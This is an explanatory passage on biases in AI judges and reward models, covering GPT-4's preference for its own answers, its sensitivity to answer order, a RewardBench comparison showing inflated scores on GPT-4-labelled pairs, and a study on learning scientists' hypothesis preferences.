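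All these ratings reflect the standards of the model that gives them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. When AI judges compare answers, they are also sensitive to the order in which the answers appear. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite research that puts this sensitivity at 25% to 75%, compared with about 5% for their own human annotators. Rating each answer separately avoids the effect of order, but not the model's preference for answers like its own.

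A reward model can inherit such preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human judgements, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. They used six sets of difficult pairs from RewardBench:

| Who decided which answer was better | Trained on human judgements | Trained partly on GPT-4's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
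| People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The two models scored nearly the same on benchmarks labelled by people. On those labelled by GPT-4, the model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements scored 11 to 19 points higher. This isn't a controlled test, because the models also differ in other ways, including their base models. But it suggests that a benchmark with AI-made labels can make an AI teacher look more accurate than it is.

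Human standards can be hard to learn even from the people who hold them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists rate sets of five research hypotheses, converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, excluding ties, and trained reward models that also received each scientist's own ideas as context. The best model predicted about 61% of held-out preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistent ratings, which no model could predict. If the rest reflects real differences in scientific judgement, having an AI teacher rate more hypotheses won't remove it, because extra ratings from the same model reduce random error but don't change the model's standard.
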